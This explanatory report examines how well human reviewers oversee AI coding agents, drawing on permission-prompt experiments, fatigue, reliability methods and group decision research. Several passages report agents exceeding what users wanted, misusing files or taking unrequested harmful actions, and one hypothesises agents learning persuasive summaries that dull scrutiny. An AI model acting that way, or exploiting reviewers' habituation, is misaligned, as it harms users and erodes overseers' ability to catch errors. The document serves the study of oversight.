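Habituation is the decline of scrutiny after many similar and mostly harmless requests. Coding agents can cause it, because many ask for permission before running each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how carefully people answer these requests. The AI company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

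Testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a program that uses a language model to allow or block each action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

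The fall during the session accounts for few of the misses. If testers had kept stopping 17% of the dangerous commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179, which is 36 more than they did, and would still have approved 874. They may have approved so many from the start because they brought the habit from their own jobs, or because they didn't care much what happened to a test environment. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been less careful all along.

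Anthropic's counts also imply that human testers would have added little to the classifier. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that it allowed, about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Together, a tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), hardly more than the classifier alone. Commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so an assessor cannot multiply the two miss rates as if the checks were independent.

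In everyday use, people approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve nearly every prompt if nearly all were harmless, so one cannot infer the catch rate from approval rates alone. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more when asked about the work as a whole. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so these rejections do not show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

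Many users stop answering the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same 80, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. People choose which incidents to report publicly, so these counts are weak evidence of how common each problem is, but they show that an attentive reviewer can fail for lack of information.

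Anthropic published its experiment to support a commercial decision, making its classifier the default. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and people who do may read more carefully. With more than a thousand testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the figure applies to other people doing other work.

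Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the classifier. This is consistent with the experiment, but a language model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may also have differed in the work they were doing.

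Anthropic was more cautious about the software in an earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic wrote that moving to the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment measured hurried or indifferent reviewers, so it gives no catch rate for careful ones.

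An assessor can still allow for a decline. At 42 referrals an hour, each of the three people in the invented group handles 14 an hour and reaches 50 after about three and a half hours. If they catch 80% of wrong referrals up to that point and 50% afterwards, they average about 63% over an eight-hour shift and miss about 1.2 of the 3.4 wrong referrals. Applying the 80% rate to the whole shift would put the number missed at about 0.7. If breaks restore the higher rate, the assessor can restart the count of referrals after each break, but Anthropic's experiment did not test whether they do.

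### Reviewing agents' code for months

A single session cannot show what happens over months of ordinary work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents proposed to open-source projects during 2025. Each person reviewed at least ten changes. Reviewers could approve a change, ask for revisions or only comment, so a change that nobody approved at once was not necessarily rejected.

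| Measure | First tenth of reviewers' experience | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested revisions | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while comments on particular lines fell by 22%. When Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's record into an earlier and a later half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. This increase is smaller than 14.5 points mainly because the rate rose gradually and each half is an average. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

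Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, but reviewers may have been right to trust the agents' code more. The agents received updates during 2025, so their code may have improved. The data rule out a general rise in leniency, because approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the period. The agents' changes did not get smaller either, although a change can improve without getting shorter.

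When Yu and colleagues allowed for both reviewers' experience and the date, approval rose with experience for 65% of the reviewers they could analyse and with the date for only 46%. This is the best evidence against general improvement in the agents as the main cause of rising approval, because better code should make approval depend mainly on the date. Experience could still lead to justified trust if reviewers learned what an agent does well or teams learned to give it more suitable tasks.

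The drop in comments is harder to interpret than Yu and colleagues suggest. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would keep inspecting as closely as before, and found that people whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers mostly comment when they find something to discuss, so comments could also fall because the code improved. The median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this probably reflects time spent waiting rather than reading.

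A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that at first 36% of the changes are sound, and that reviewers approve 60% of the sound ones and 10% of the faulty ones. They then approve 28% of all changes. Two quite different developments would raise this to 42%:

- The share of sound changes rises to 64% and reviewers check as carefully as before. Faulty changes that reviewers approve fall from 6.4% of all changes to 3.6%.
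- The code stays the same and reviewers start approving 32% of the faulty changes. Faulty changes that they approve rise from 6.4% of the total to about 20%.

Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, so their data cannot distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them would require counting the defects later found in approved code and comparing the counts for early and late reviews. An organisation that records its defects can make this comparison for its own reviewers.

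### Losing the skill to intervene

A supervisor who catches a fault that the agents cannot fix must then deal with it. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, typically monitoring and taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires practised skill, but an operator who only monitors gets no practice. The best known of the ironies she described is that more successful automation leaves the operator with less practice and harder problems.

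She described several ways the ability fades. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the timing and size of corrections. Experienced plant operators move a process smoothly to a new setting, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Knowledge is also harder to recall when people seldom use it, and it develops only through use and feedback, which a classroom course does not replace.

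Even a skilled person needs to know what the system is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor of the invented group who has been reading unrelated referrals may have to work this out within the ten minutes before a wrong action becomes irreversible.

Monitoring can also be impossible in principle. If an organisation automates a decision because software makes it better and faster than people can, a person cannot check in real time that the software is deciding correctly, and can at most judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on studies of process control and vigilance. It does not measure how quickly supervisors lose their skills.

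In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, people who approve an agent's work gradually lose the judgement and knowledge of the field that they need to evaluate it. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that weaken scrutiny further.

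This is a position paper and reports no new experiment. It reviews studies in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. It also cites early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity, and developers' reports of losing concentration. These findings make skill loss plausible, but most concern people who use AI to do a task, and none of the studies described followed supervisors over months to see whether they got worse at catching errors. The feedback loop is also a hypothesis about what could happen in training.

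Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. The first reply is convincing about how hard the work is, but people can also build skill through a difficult task if they practise it and learn when they were wrong. Whether supervisors improve may depend largely on whether they find out about the errors they approved. Researchers could settle this by testing how well people find faults unaided, before and after several months of supervising agents, and comparing them with colleagues who continued to do the work by hand.

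Bainbridge also noted the worry that automated plants in 1983 relied on the skills of operators who had once run them manually, and that later operators would not have those skills. If the three people in the invented group maintained the service themselves before the agents arrived, their three-minute reviews may depend on that experience. An assessor who measures only them will learn little about how their successors would perform.

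## Estimating how much performance varies with stress, fatigue and the individual

The review times and catch rates used so far describe a typical reviewer in a typical hour, but reviewers differ from one another, and each one's performance varies from hour to hour. Suppose the three people in the invented group catch 95%, 80% and 50% of wrong referrals. Their average is 75%, but if they share the referrals equally, the weakest reviewer accounts for two-thirds of the misses.

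Averages over time can mislead in the same way. Suppose a review takes two and a half minutes by day and three and a half at night, which averages three. At 42 referrals an hour, Erlang's formula gives a mean wait of 1.6 minutes for a steady three-minute average, but the mean wait over both shifts is 2.5 minutes because the slower night reviews add more waiting than the faster day reviews save.

Conditions that impair performance also tend to occur together. An emergency at 4 a.m. puts time pressure and stress on people who are already tired, so an assessor needs to know how each condition affects performance and how the effects combine.

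### Sleep loss

The best-known comparison is Dawson and Reid's *Fatigue, Alcohol and Performance Impairment* (1997). Forty volunteers repeatedly took a computer test of hand-eye coordination, once while staying awake for 28 hours from 8 a.m. and once while drinking alcohol every half hour until their blood alcohol reached 0.10%. After 17 hours awake they did about as badly as at 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in many countries, and after 24 hours about as badly as at 0.10%.

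The comparison with alcohol makes the loss in performance sound worse than it was. Scores fell by about 0.74% for each hour awake after the tenth, or roughly 5% by the 17th hour and 10% by the 24th. The volunteers reached those hours at 1 a.m. and 8 a.m., so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of being awake for a long time from that of being awake at night, though a night-shift supervisor is usually subject to both.

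Judging a referral is quite different from steering a marker on a screen, and sleep loss affects some tasks more than others. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 articles on short-term sleep loss, Lim and Dinges found that lapses of simple attention increased by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, while accuracy on reasoning tests hardly changed. Tired supervisors may therefore be slow to notice a fault but reason fairly well about it once somebody points it out.

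People also misjudge how tired they are. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Van Dongen and colleagues assigned 48 healthy adults to spend four, six or eight hours a night in bed for two weeks, or to go three nights without sleep. By the end, people restricted to six hours or less performed as badly as people who had missed one or two nights of sleep, yet they reported feeling only slightly sleepy. Asking supervisors whether they feel fit to work is therefore a weak check on their fatigue.

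Some people cope with sleep loss much better than others. In a 2004 experiment, Van Dongen and colleagues kept 21 adults awake for 36 hours on three occasions. Stable differences between individuals explained about two-thirds to nine-tenths of the variation in impairment, depending on the measure. The people most impaired the first time tended to be most impaired again, so testing one alert crew member is a poor way to predict how the rest of a night crew will perform.

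### Stress and narrowed attention

Weltman, Smith and Egstrom (1971) shut volunteers in a pressure chamber and led them to believe, falsely, that the pressure was rising as it would in a 60-foot dive. These volunteers did as well as a comparison group on a task in the centre of their view, but they missed more of the lights at the edge. A supervisor stressed by one failing agent may likewise handle it competently but miss an alarm from another.

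Laboratory stress has fairly small effects on other abilities. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016) pooled 51 studies and found that acute stress reduced working memory by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the ability to switch between tasks or rules by about three-tenths. Typical stressors in this research are public speaking and holding a hand in ice water. Someone who may be about to lose the company's customer database is probably under more stress than the participants in these studies, but researchers cannot ethically create such situations.

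Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, object to systems that refer an agent's actions to a human reviewer based only on how risky or uncertain those actions are, because such systems assume that the reviewer's capacity is constant. Their example is a sailor who watches a submarine's cybersecurity display alongside other duties. The sailor is busiest in shallow, crowded water, where an intrusion would also do the most damage. Conklin and colleagues suggest estimating the sailor's load from data the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels. This is a hypothesis, and they have not yet tested whether such data predict how well people review.

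### Too much work and too little

Workload is hard to measure directly. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reports that researchers have no commonly accepted definition of workload, and that measuring it by performance, people's own ratings or bodily signs such as heart rate often gives conflicting results. The same task can also overload one person and leave another with time to spare. The working limit of 70% utilisation is therefore only a rough guide for any individual.

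Too little work can also harm performance. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings et al., 2013), 30 people supervised simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles needed input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and participants were distracted almost half the time. However, four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time. The second-best performer switched regularly between the task and other things, and still helped the vehicles when necessary. Looking away is probably safe if people look back often enough, but with a ten-minute deadline they can look away only briefly.

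### Experts who disagree with each other and with themselves

Experts vary even when they are rested and unhurried. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an audit at an insurance company. Executives wrote realistic cases, and several underwriters, the employees who set premiums, priced each case separately. For every pair of underwriters, the auditors divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. The median result was 55%, equivalent to one underwriter asking for $9,500 and another for $16,700. Executives had expected about 10%. The book does not name the company, and the underwriters may have disagreed more than most, but they were doing their normal kind of work.

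Experts also contradict their own earlier judgements. Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) asked seven experienced software professionals to estimate how long 60 programming tasks would take. Over three months, each estimated six of the tasks twice. Each person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average. The sample is small, but the participants were software experts judging software work, which is close to what the invented group does.

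Mood is one possible reason for such changes. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, review evidence that people overestimate bad outcomes after seeing unrelated upsetting material. They also report that people give more weight to information from sources they regard as authorities. Two identical referrals might therefore get different answers because one arrived after a bad phone call or carried a senior engineer's name.

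An assessor can measure inconsistency between reviewers without knowing the right answers. If one reviewer approves a referral and another rejects it, at least one of them is wrong.

### How SPAR-H turns conditions into a number

Human reliability analysis is the branch of engineering that estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is a simple method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for nuclear plants. An analyst starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis, which includes noticing and deciding, or 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then rates eight conditions and multiplies that probability by a factor for each. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) explains how the method's developers chose the numbers. The table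 gives the unfavourable ratings for diagnosis in the 2005 version.

| Condition | Poor rating | Worst rating |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Barely adequate: ×10 | Inadequate: certain failure |
| Stress | High: ×2 | Extreme: ×5 |
| Complexity | Moderate: ×2 | High: ×5 |
| Experience and training | Low: ×10 | – |
| Procedures | Poor: ×5 | None: ×50 |
| Displays and controls | Poor: ×10 | Missing or misleading: ×50 |
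| Fitness for duty | Degraded: ×5 | Unfit: certain failure |
| Work processes | Poor: ×2 | – |

Favourable ratings lower the estimate. Extra time, for example, multiplies it by 0.1.

Suppose a tired operator (×5) under high stress (×2) has barely enough time (×10) to diagnose a fault. The combined multiplier M is 100, and 0.01 × 100 gives a probability of 1, or certain failure. With one more poor rating, the product would be greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, the SPAR-H manual therefore requires a correction:

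P(error) = (base × M) / (base × (M − 1) + 1)

For this operator:

P(error) = (0.01 × 100) / (0.01 × 99 + 1) = 1 / 1.99 ≈ 0.50

The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability. Multiplying the base odds of 1 to 99 by 100 gives 100 to 99, or roughly even odds.

The correction applies only when at least three conditions are unfavourable. If the same operator were tired and short of time but not stressed, the analyst would multiply the factors without it and get 0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.50. High stress is supposed to double the estimate, but adding it also triggers the correction, so the estimate barely changes. The method is too coarse for small differences between its results to mean much.

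### Where the multipliers come from

Blackman helped develop SPAR-H, and he and Boring openly acknowledge its weaknesses. Most of the original multipliers come from THERP, an older and more laborious method with a handbook published in 1983. In THERP, the chance of failing to diagnose an abnormal event is 0.1 within 20 minutes, 0.01 within 30 minutes and 0.001 within an hour. SPAR-H uses 30 minutes as its normal case, which gives multipliers of 10 for 20 minutes and 0.1 for an hour.

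SPAR-H's multipliers for complexity come from THERP's estimates for operators facing several alarms at once. The estimated chance of error is 0.001 for three alarms, 0.002 for four and 0.005 for six. Dividing the last two by the first gives multipliers of 2 and 5, which SPAR-H applies to every kind of complexity, including kinds unrelated to alarms.

The evidence for stress and fitness is thinner. For diagnosis under extreme stress, THERP gives an error probability of 0.25, five times SPAR-H's 0.05. Boring and Blackman note the shortage of data on extreme stress, which is acknowledged in THERP. For fitness, SPAR-H's developers found little evidence for distinguishing degrees of impairment. In 1995 they used a cautious multiplier of 25 for anyone unfit. In 1999 they replaced it with 5 for degraded fitness and certain failure for unfitness, drawing on the HEART method. The multiplier of 5 therefore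 does not measure how a night without sleep affects diagnosis.

SPAR-H also leaves out the effects of having too little to do, which THERP includes. An analyst using SPAR-H could therefore rate a bored supervisor on a quiet night as under no unusual stress and predict normal performance.

Multiplying the effects of different conditions assumes that they don't overlap, but they may. A tired person needs longer to diagnose a fault, so an analyst who rates both fitness and time as poor may count part of the effect of fatigue twice. Boring and Blackman say that the method does not guarantee valid estimates, and advise analysts to compare its results with operating history and expert knowledge of the task.

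### Comparing predictions with simulator crews

The NRC and organisations from ten countries tested such methods at the Halden research simulator in Norway, and the NRC published the lessons in *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014). Fourteen crews of licensed operators each handled four simulated emergencies. Without knowing the results, thirteen teams of analysts used various methods, including SPAR-H, to predict how likely the crews were to fail at particular tasks. The people who scored the crews did not know the predictions.

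One task was to find and isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube. All 14 crews did this in the basic version. In a harder version, where radiation indicators had also failed, seven of the 14 did not meet the task's requirements. The operators had the same kind of training and faced the same emergency, so the missing indications accounted for most of the difference. But the average failure rate of 50% does not explain why half of the crews still succeeded without them.

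The NRC found that crews took different routes through the same procedures, so they received information at different times and with the plant in different states. They also differed in how they divided tasks and communicated. In another scenario, crews concentrated so hard on restoring the water supply that they did not react to abnormal water levels on their displays. This resembles the narrowed attention in the pressure-chamber experiment, although the work may have absorbed the crews whether or not they were under stress.

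Predictions for the same task differed significantly between methods. Many did not rank the tasks in the right order of difficulty, and some gave very easy and very hard tasks probabilities that differed by less than a factor of ten. Some analysts were too optimistic about the hardest tasks, even when they had correctly described what would make those tasks hard. No method gave consistently pessimistic predictions, so an assessor cannot assume that any method's errors will be on the safe side.

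Analysts could also be too pessimistic about recovery. In one scenario, all the crews that missed the deadline for starting emergency cooling still started it before the simulated core was damaged, although analysts commonly assume that a crew that fails once is more likely to fail at the next step. The crews may have realized what they had missed when they saw signs that the plant was getting worse.

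*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a later study that compared analysts who used the same method. Nine teams of analysts made predictions for up to four crews at a US plant's training simulator, and could visit the plant and interview its trainers. All four crews failed the hardest task, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the two easier ones.

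Most teams ranked the tasks correctly, but many underestimated how often crews would fail the hardest one. For most tasks, teams using the same method came within about a factor of ten of each other. SPAR-H gave less consistent results than the other three methods that Liao and colleagues compared, though only two teams used each method. Analysts disagreed partly because the methods left them to decide how thoroughly to study a task and how to rate its conditions. If a second analyst rated the tired, stressed operator's available time as normal rather than barely adequate, that one change would lower the estimate from 0.50 to 0.10.

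Neither study had enough crews to test the small probabilities that SPAR-H starts from. Even if all 14 of 14 attempts succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 19%. Confirming that a rate is no higher than 1% would take about 300 attempts without a failure. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that analysts underestimate the chance of failure on hard tasks than that their estimates for easy tasks are correct.

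### The invented group at night

Suppose one of the 50 agents makes a serious mistake at 4 a.m., and the person who has to diagnose it has been awake for 20 hours. An assessor would reasonably rate that person's fitness as degraded and stress as high. If the time available is also barely adequate, SPAR-H gives about a 50% chance of a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1% under normal conditions.

An assessor who has measured response times can account for lateness separately, as in the NRC's newer method. To avoid counting time twice, SPAR-H's time rating then stays at normal. Suppose the median time from first sign to completed reversal rises from three minutes by day to four at night, with the same spread as before and ten minutes available. Then:

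P(failure) = P(too late) + P(in time) × P(error)

by day: 0.066 + 0.934 × 0.01 ≈ 0.08

at night: 0.126 + 0.874 × 0.10 ≈ 0.21

Night work makes failure nearly three times as likely by this calculation and 50 times as likely by the full SPAR-H ratings. Both estimates are much less certain than the conclusion that night work makes failure more likely.

Ordinary referrals need a different starting point from SPAR-H's base error rate of 0.01, which is for trained crews responding to an alarm. The software testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of the dangerous commands. The earlier calculation assumed that a fresh reviewer misses 20% of wrong referrals, which is odds of 1 to 4. If fatigue multiplies those odds by 5, they become 5 to 4, and the reviewer misses 56%. This is more plausible than multiplying the 20% itself by 5, which would mean missing every wrong referral. At 42 referrals an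 hour, about 1.9 of the 3.4 wrong referrals in an eight-hour shift would then get past the group, compared with 0.7 if everyone stayed fresh. If fatigue only doubled the odds, about 1.1 would get past. The decline during repeated checking could add to these misses.

Slower reviews also reduce the number of agents the group can supervise. At three and a half minutes each, three people can review about 51 referrals an hour. If they are busy no more than 70% of the time, they can review 36 an hour, which is what 18 agents produce. Each person could then supervise six agents at night instead of seven, without allowing for the errors that tired people make.

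## Judging whether a group decides more reliably than its members

When a tired reviewer misses a fault, a colleague who checks the same referral may still catch it. How often that happens depends on how good each reviewer is, how the group combines their answers into one decision, and whether the reviewers tend to miss the same faults.

### Majorities and vetoes

Condorcet showed in 1785 that, under certain conditions, a group's majority vote is more likely to be right than any single member. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) gives the modern version. The group must be voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member must have the same chance of being right, greater than one half, and the members' errors must be independent. Under these conditions, the majority's accuracy also approaches certainty as the group grows.

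For three reviewers who each catch a share p of faults:

majority catches = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

any one may block: catches = 1 − (1 − p)³

| Catch rate of each reviewer | Majority of three | Any one of three may block |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 13.6% | 5% | 35% |

If 11 reviewers each catch 70% of faults, a majority of them would catch 92%. But if each reviewer catches less than half, the theorem implies that a majority would catch fewer faults than a single reviewer. Among three reviewers who each catch only 13.6% of faults, as Anthropic's testers did, two will seldom object to the same fault. A majority of 11 such reviewers would catch fewer than one fault in 500.

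A veto rule, which lets any reviewer block an action, avoids this problem but produces more false stops. Suppose each reviewer wrongly stops 5% of harmless actions. Three reviewers deciding by majority would stop 0.7% of them, but under a veto rule they would stop 14%. If 1% of actions are faulty and each reviewer catches 70% of those, the veto rule produces between 14 and 15 false stops for every fault it catches. That may be acceptable if a stop causes a two-minute pause, but not if it takes a payment system offline.

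### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann list common causes that affect several people at once, such as shared evidence, shared training, or a hot and noisy room. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent if they have all heard the same lying witness.

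Suppose that 90% of faults are clear and each reviewer catches 75% of them, while the other 10% look harmless and each reviewer catches only 25% of them. Each reviewer still catches 70% of all faults on average, and a majority vote among three catches 77.5%, almost as many as before. But adding reviewers can never raise the majority's catch rate above 90%, because larger groups do worse on the misleading faults, which may be the ones that matter most. A majority vote catches 16% of these with three reviewers and almost none with a hundred.

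THERP, the reliability method from which SPAR-H took many of its multipliers, has formulas for dependent errors. Let k be the chance that the second person would miss a fault if the two checks were independent. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that THERP's five formulas are all versions of one:

P(second misses, given that the first missed) = k + a(1 − k)

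Here a is the degree of dependence, from 0 for independent checks to 1 for checks that always fail together. The table applies the formula to two checkers who each miss 10%.

| THERP's level | a | Second misses what the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

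Under high dependence, the second checker roughly halves the number of missed faults, whereas an independent one would cut it to a tenth. A third, equally dependent checker would bring the joint miss rate to about 3%, compared with 0.1% if all three were independent.

The values of a have no documented basis. According to Yang and Park, the handbook recommended revising them once there were data, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Herberger and Boring also criticise THERP for covering the range of possible dependence unevenly. Yang and Park tried to estimate a from the errors of student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. For eight pairs of actions, they got values from about 20% to 100%, with the highest for neighbouring steps on the same screen. Each value comes from 12 to 16 students, only one or two of whom failed both actions. A pair of actions that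 no student failed together would have given a value of zero, but the eight include no such pair. The data also concern successive actions by one person, so they are of little help in choosing a value for two reviewers.

An assessor therefore has to ask why two people would make the same error. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, trace such errors to mindset, a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. Pressing the wrong button while understanding the situation doesn't make the next action more likely to fail, but after a misdiagnosed fault, every action based on that diagnosis is likely to be wrong. The NRC's newer model similarly examines how one failure changes the conditions for later actions.

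Whaley and Kelly warn that a long interval or a different crew does not guarantee independence, because people across an organisation can continue to share the same beliefs. New information can remove the dependence if it is strong enough to change people's understanding. In one case they analyse, a valve opened at a reactor that was shut down. Operators isolated the leak within 17 minutes, after about 2,000 gallons of coolant had drained away. If they had disbelieved the falling level, the pumps would eventually have begun to fail and set off alarms. Whaley and Kelly judged that these alarms would have forced the operators to diagnose the problem again, so they treated the next task as independent of the earlier failure. A second reviewer who only reads the same summary gets no such new information.

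### Facts that only one member knows

Discussion should help when members know different things. Stasser and Titus (1985) tested this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* by asking groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good qualities and the others had four each. In some groups, every member read all the information. In others, each member read about only two of A's good qualities but all four of his bad ones, and the descriptions made another candidate, whom most members were meant to prefer, look better than he was. Together, the four members still had all the information.

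Of the groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose candidate A, compared with fewer than a quarter of the groups whose information was divided among members. The groups with divided information mostly chose the candidate with the most initial support, and members' later recall suggested that discussion had preserved their distorted impressions.

Stasser and Titus explain part of this by chance. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all three members of a group comes up 66% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to mention facts that support the choice they already favour. If all three reviewers in the invented group have seen the agent's summary, but only one knows that the backup server is out of service, they are likely to spend their discussion on the summary.

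The finding has held up well. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) pooled 65 studies and found that groups whose information was divided among members were eight times less likely to reach the best answer than fully informed groups. Many participants were students with nothing at stake, but *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports that most groups still chose the inferior option when researchers aligned members' goals and paid them for good decisions.

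Researchers agree less about the cause. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found in an experiment that only the amount of unshared information groups discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Process gains in group decision making*, found that groups did better than their members' earlier judgements predicted but worse than they could have done. The researchers doubt that one-sided discussion is the main reason for this shortfall. People who have already formed a preference may also discount new facts. If so, making sure that everyone speaks would solve only part of the problem.

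People seem more willing to speak among acquaintances. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups a murder-mystery task. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers were most likely to identify the culprit, but when each member held some clues alone, groups that included acquaintances did best. Testing a newly assembled crew may therefore underestimate how well an established crew shares information.

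### Conformity, rank and groupthink

Even a person who knows the right answer may not give it. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines, either alone or after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People made mistakes less than 1% of the time when alone, but went along with the actors' wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices. When one actor answered correctly, participants made about a quarter as many of these errors. So a colleague who objects early can make it much easier for others to object.

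Asch's participants could see the lines clearly. Reviewers of an ambiguous server command have a better reason to defer to colleagues, who may know more than they do, but deferring still reduces the number of separate judgements. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on groups of people and machines, reports that people's opinions converge and their confidence grows once they can see one another's answers. Connected groups reliably reach agreement, but the agreement tends to be correct only if influence is not concentrated in a few members.

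Rank gives some members of a group more influence than others. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 1994) examined 37 accidents. The captain was flying in more than 80% of them, although captains and first officers usually share the flying roughly equally. In 31 of the 37, another crew member had failed to monitor or challenge an error. Junior pilots may find it harder to correct a captain than the reverse, but captains may also take the controls when conditions are difficult, which would explain some of the imbalance in who was flying. Johnson's *Human Error and Group Work* quotes research in which the captains of more effective crews stated more of their plans aloud and asked for more information. Both habits give junior members a chance to disagree.

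The evidence for groupthink, the best-known name for such failures, is much weaker than the evidence for conformity itself. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) to explain how close-knit groups of advisers suppressed their doubts before disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. He chose his historical cases partly because they ended badly, which makes it hard to tell how often similar groups decide well. Aldag and Fuller, in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), found little experimental support for the full theory. The evidence does not establish that cohesion generally makes groups decide badly, and in Gruenfeld's study, acquaintances did better than strangers when they had to pool clues. An assessor has more reason to look for specific warning signs, such as a leader who states a preference first, than to worry that a crew gets on well.

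### Two people checking the same thing

Organisations often add a second check when an error would be serious, and the EU's AI Act will require one for certain biometric identifications. A second person may catch errors the first misses, but each may also try less hard because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka's final report to NASA cites a 1989 experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

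In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether a second crew member reduces automation bias. According to the NASA report, students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs, with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the instruments on the same screen were always correct.

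Pairs did no better than people working alone. Across all conditions, crews missed an average of 1.85 (31%) of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people had each missed 31% of the events independently, both would have missed the same event less than 10% of the time, or about 0.6 of the six. Telling crews that they must verify instructions, or displaying the word "Verify", made no significant difference. Crews trained specifically about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 compared with 3.84 under normal training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

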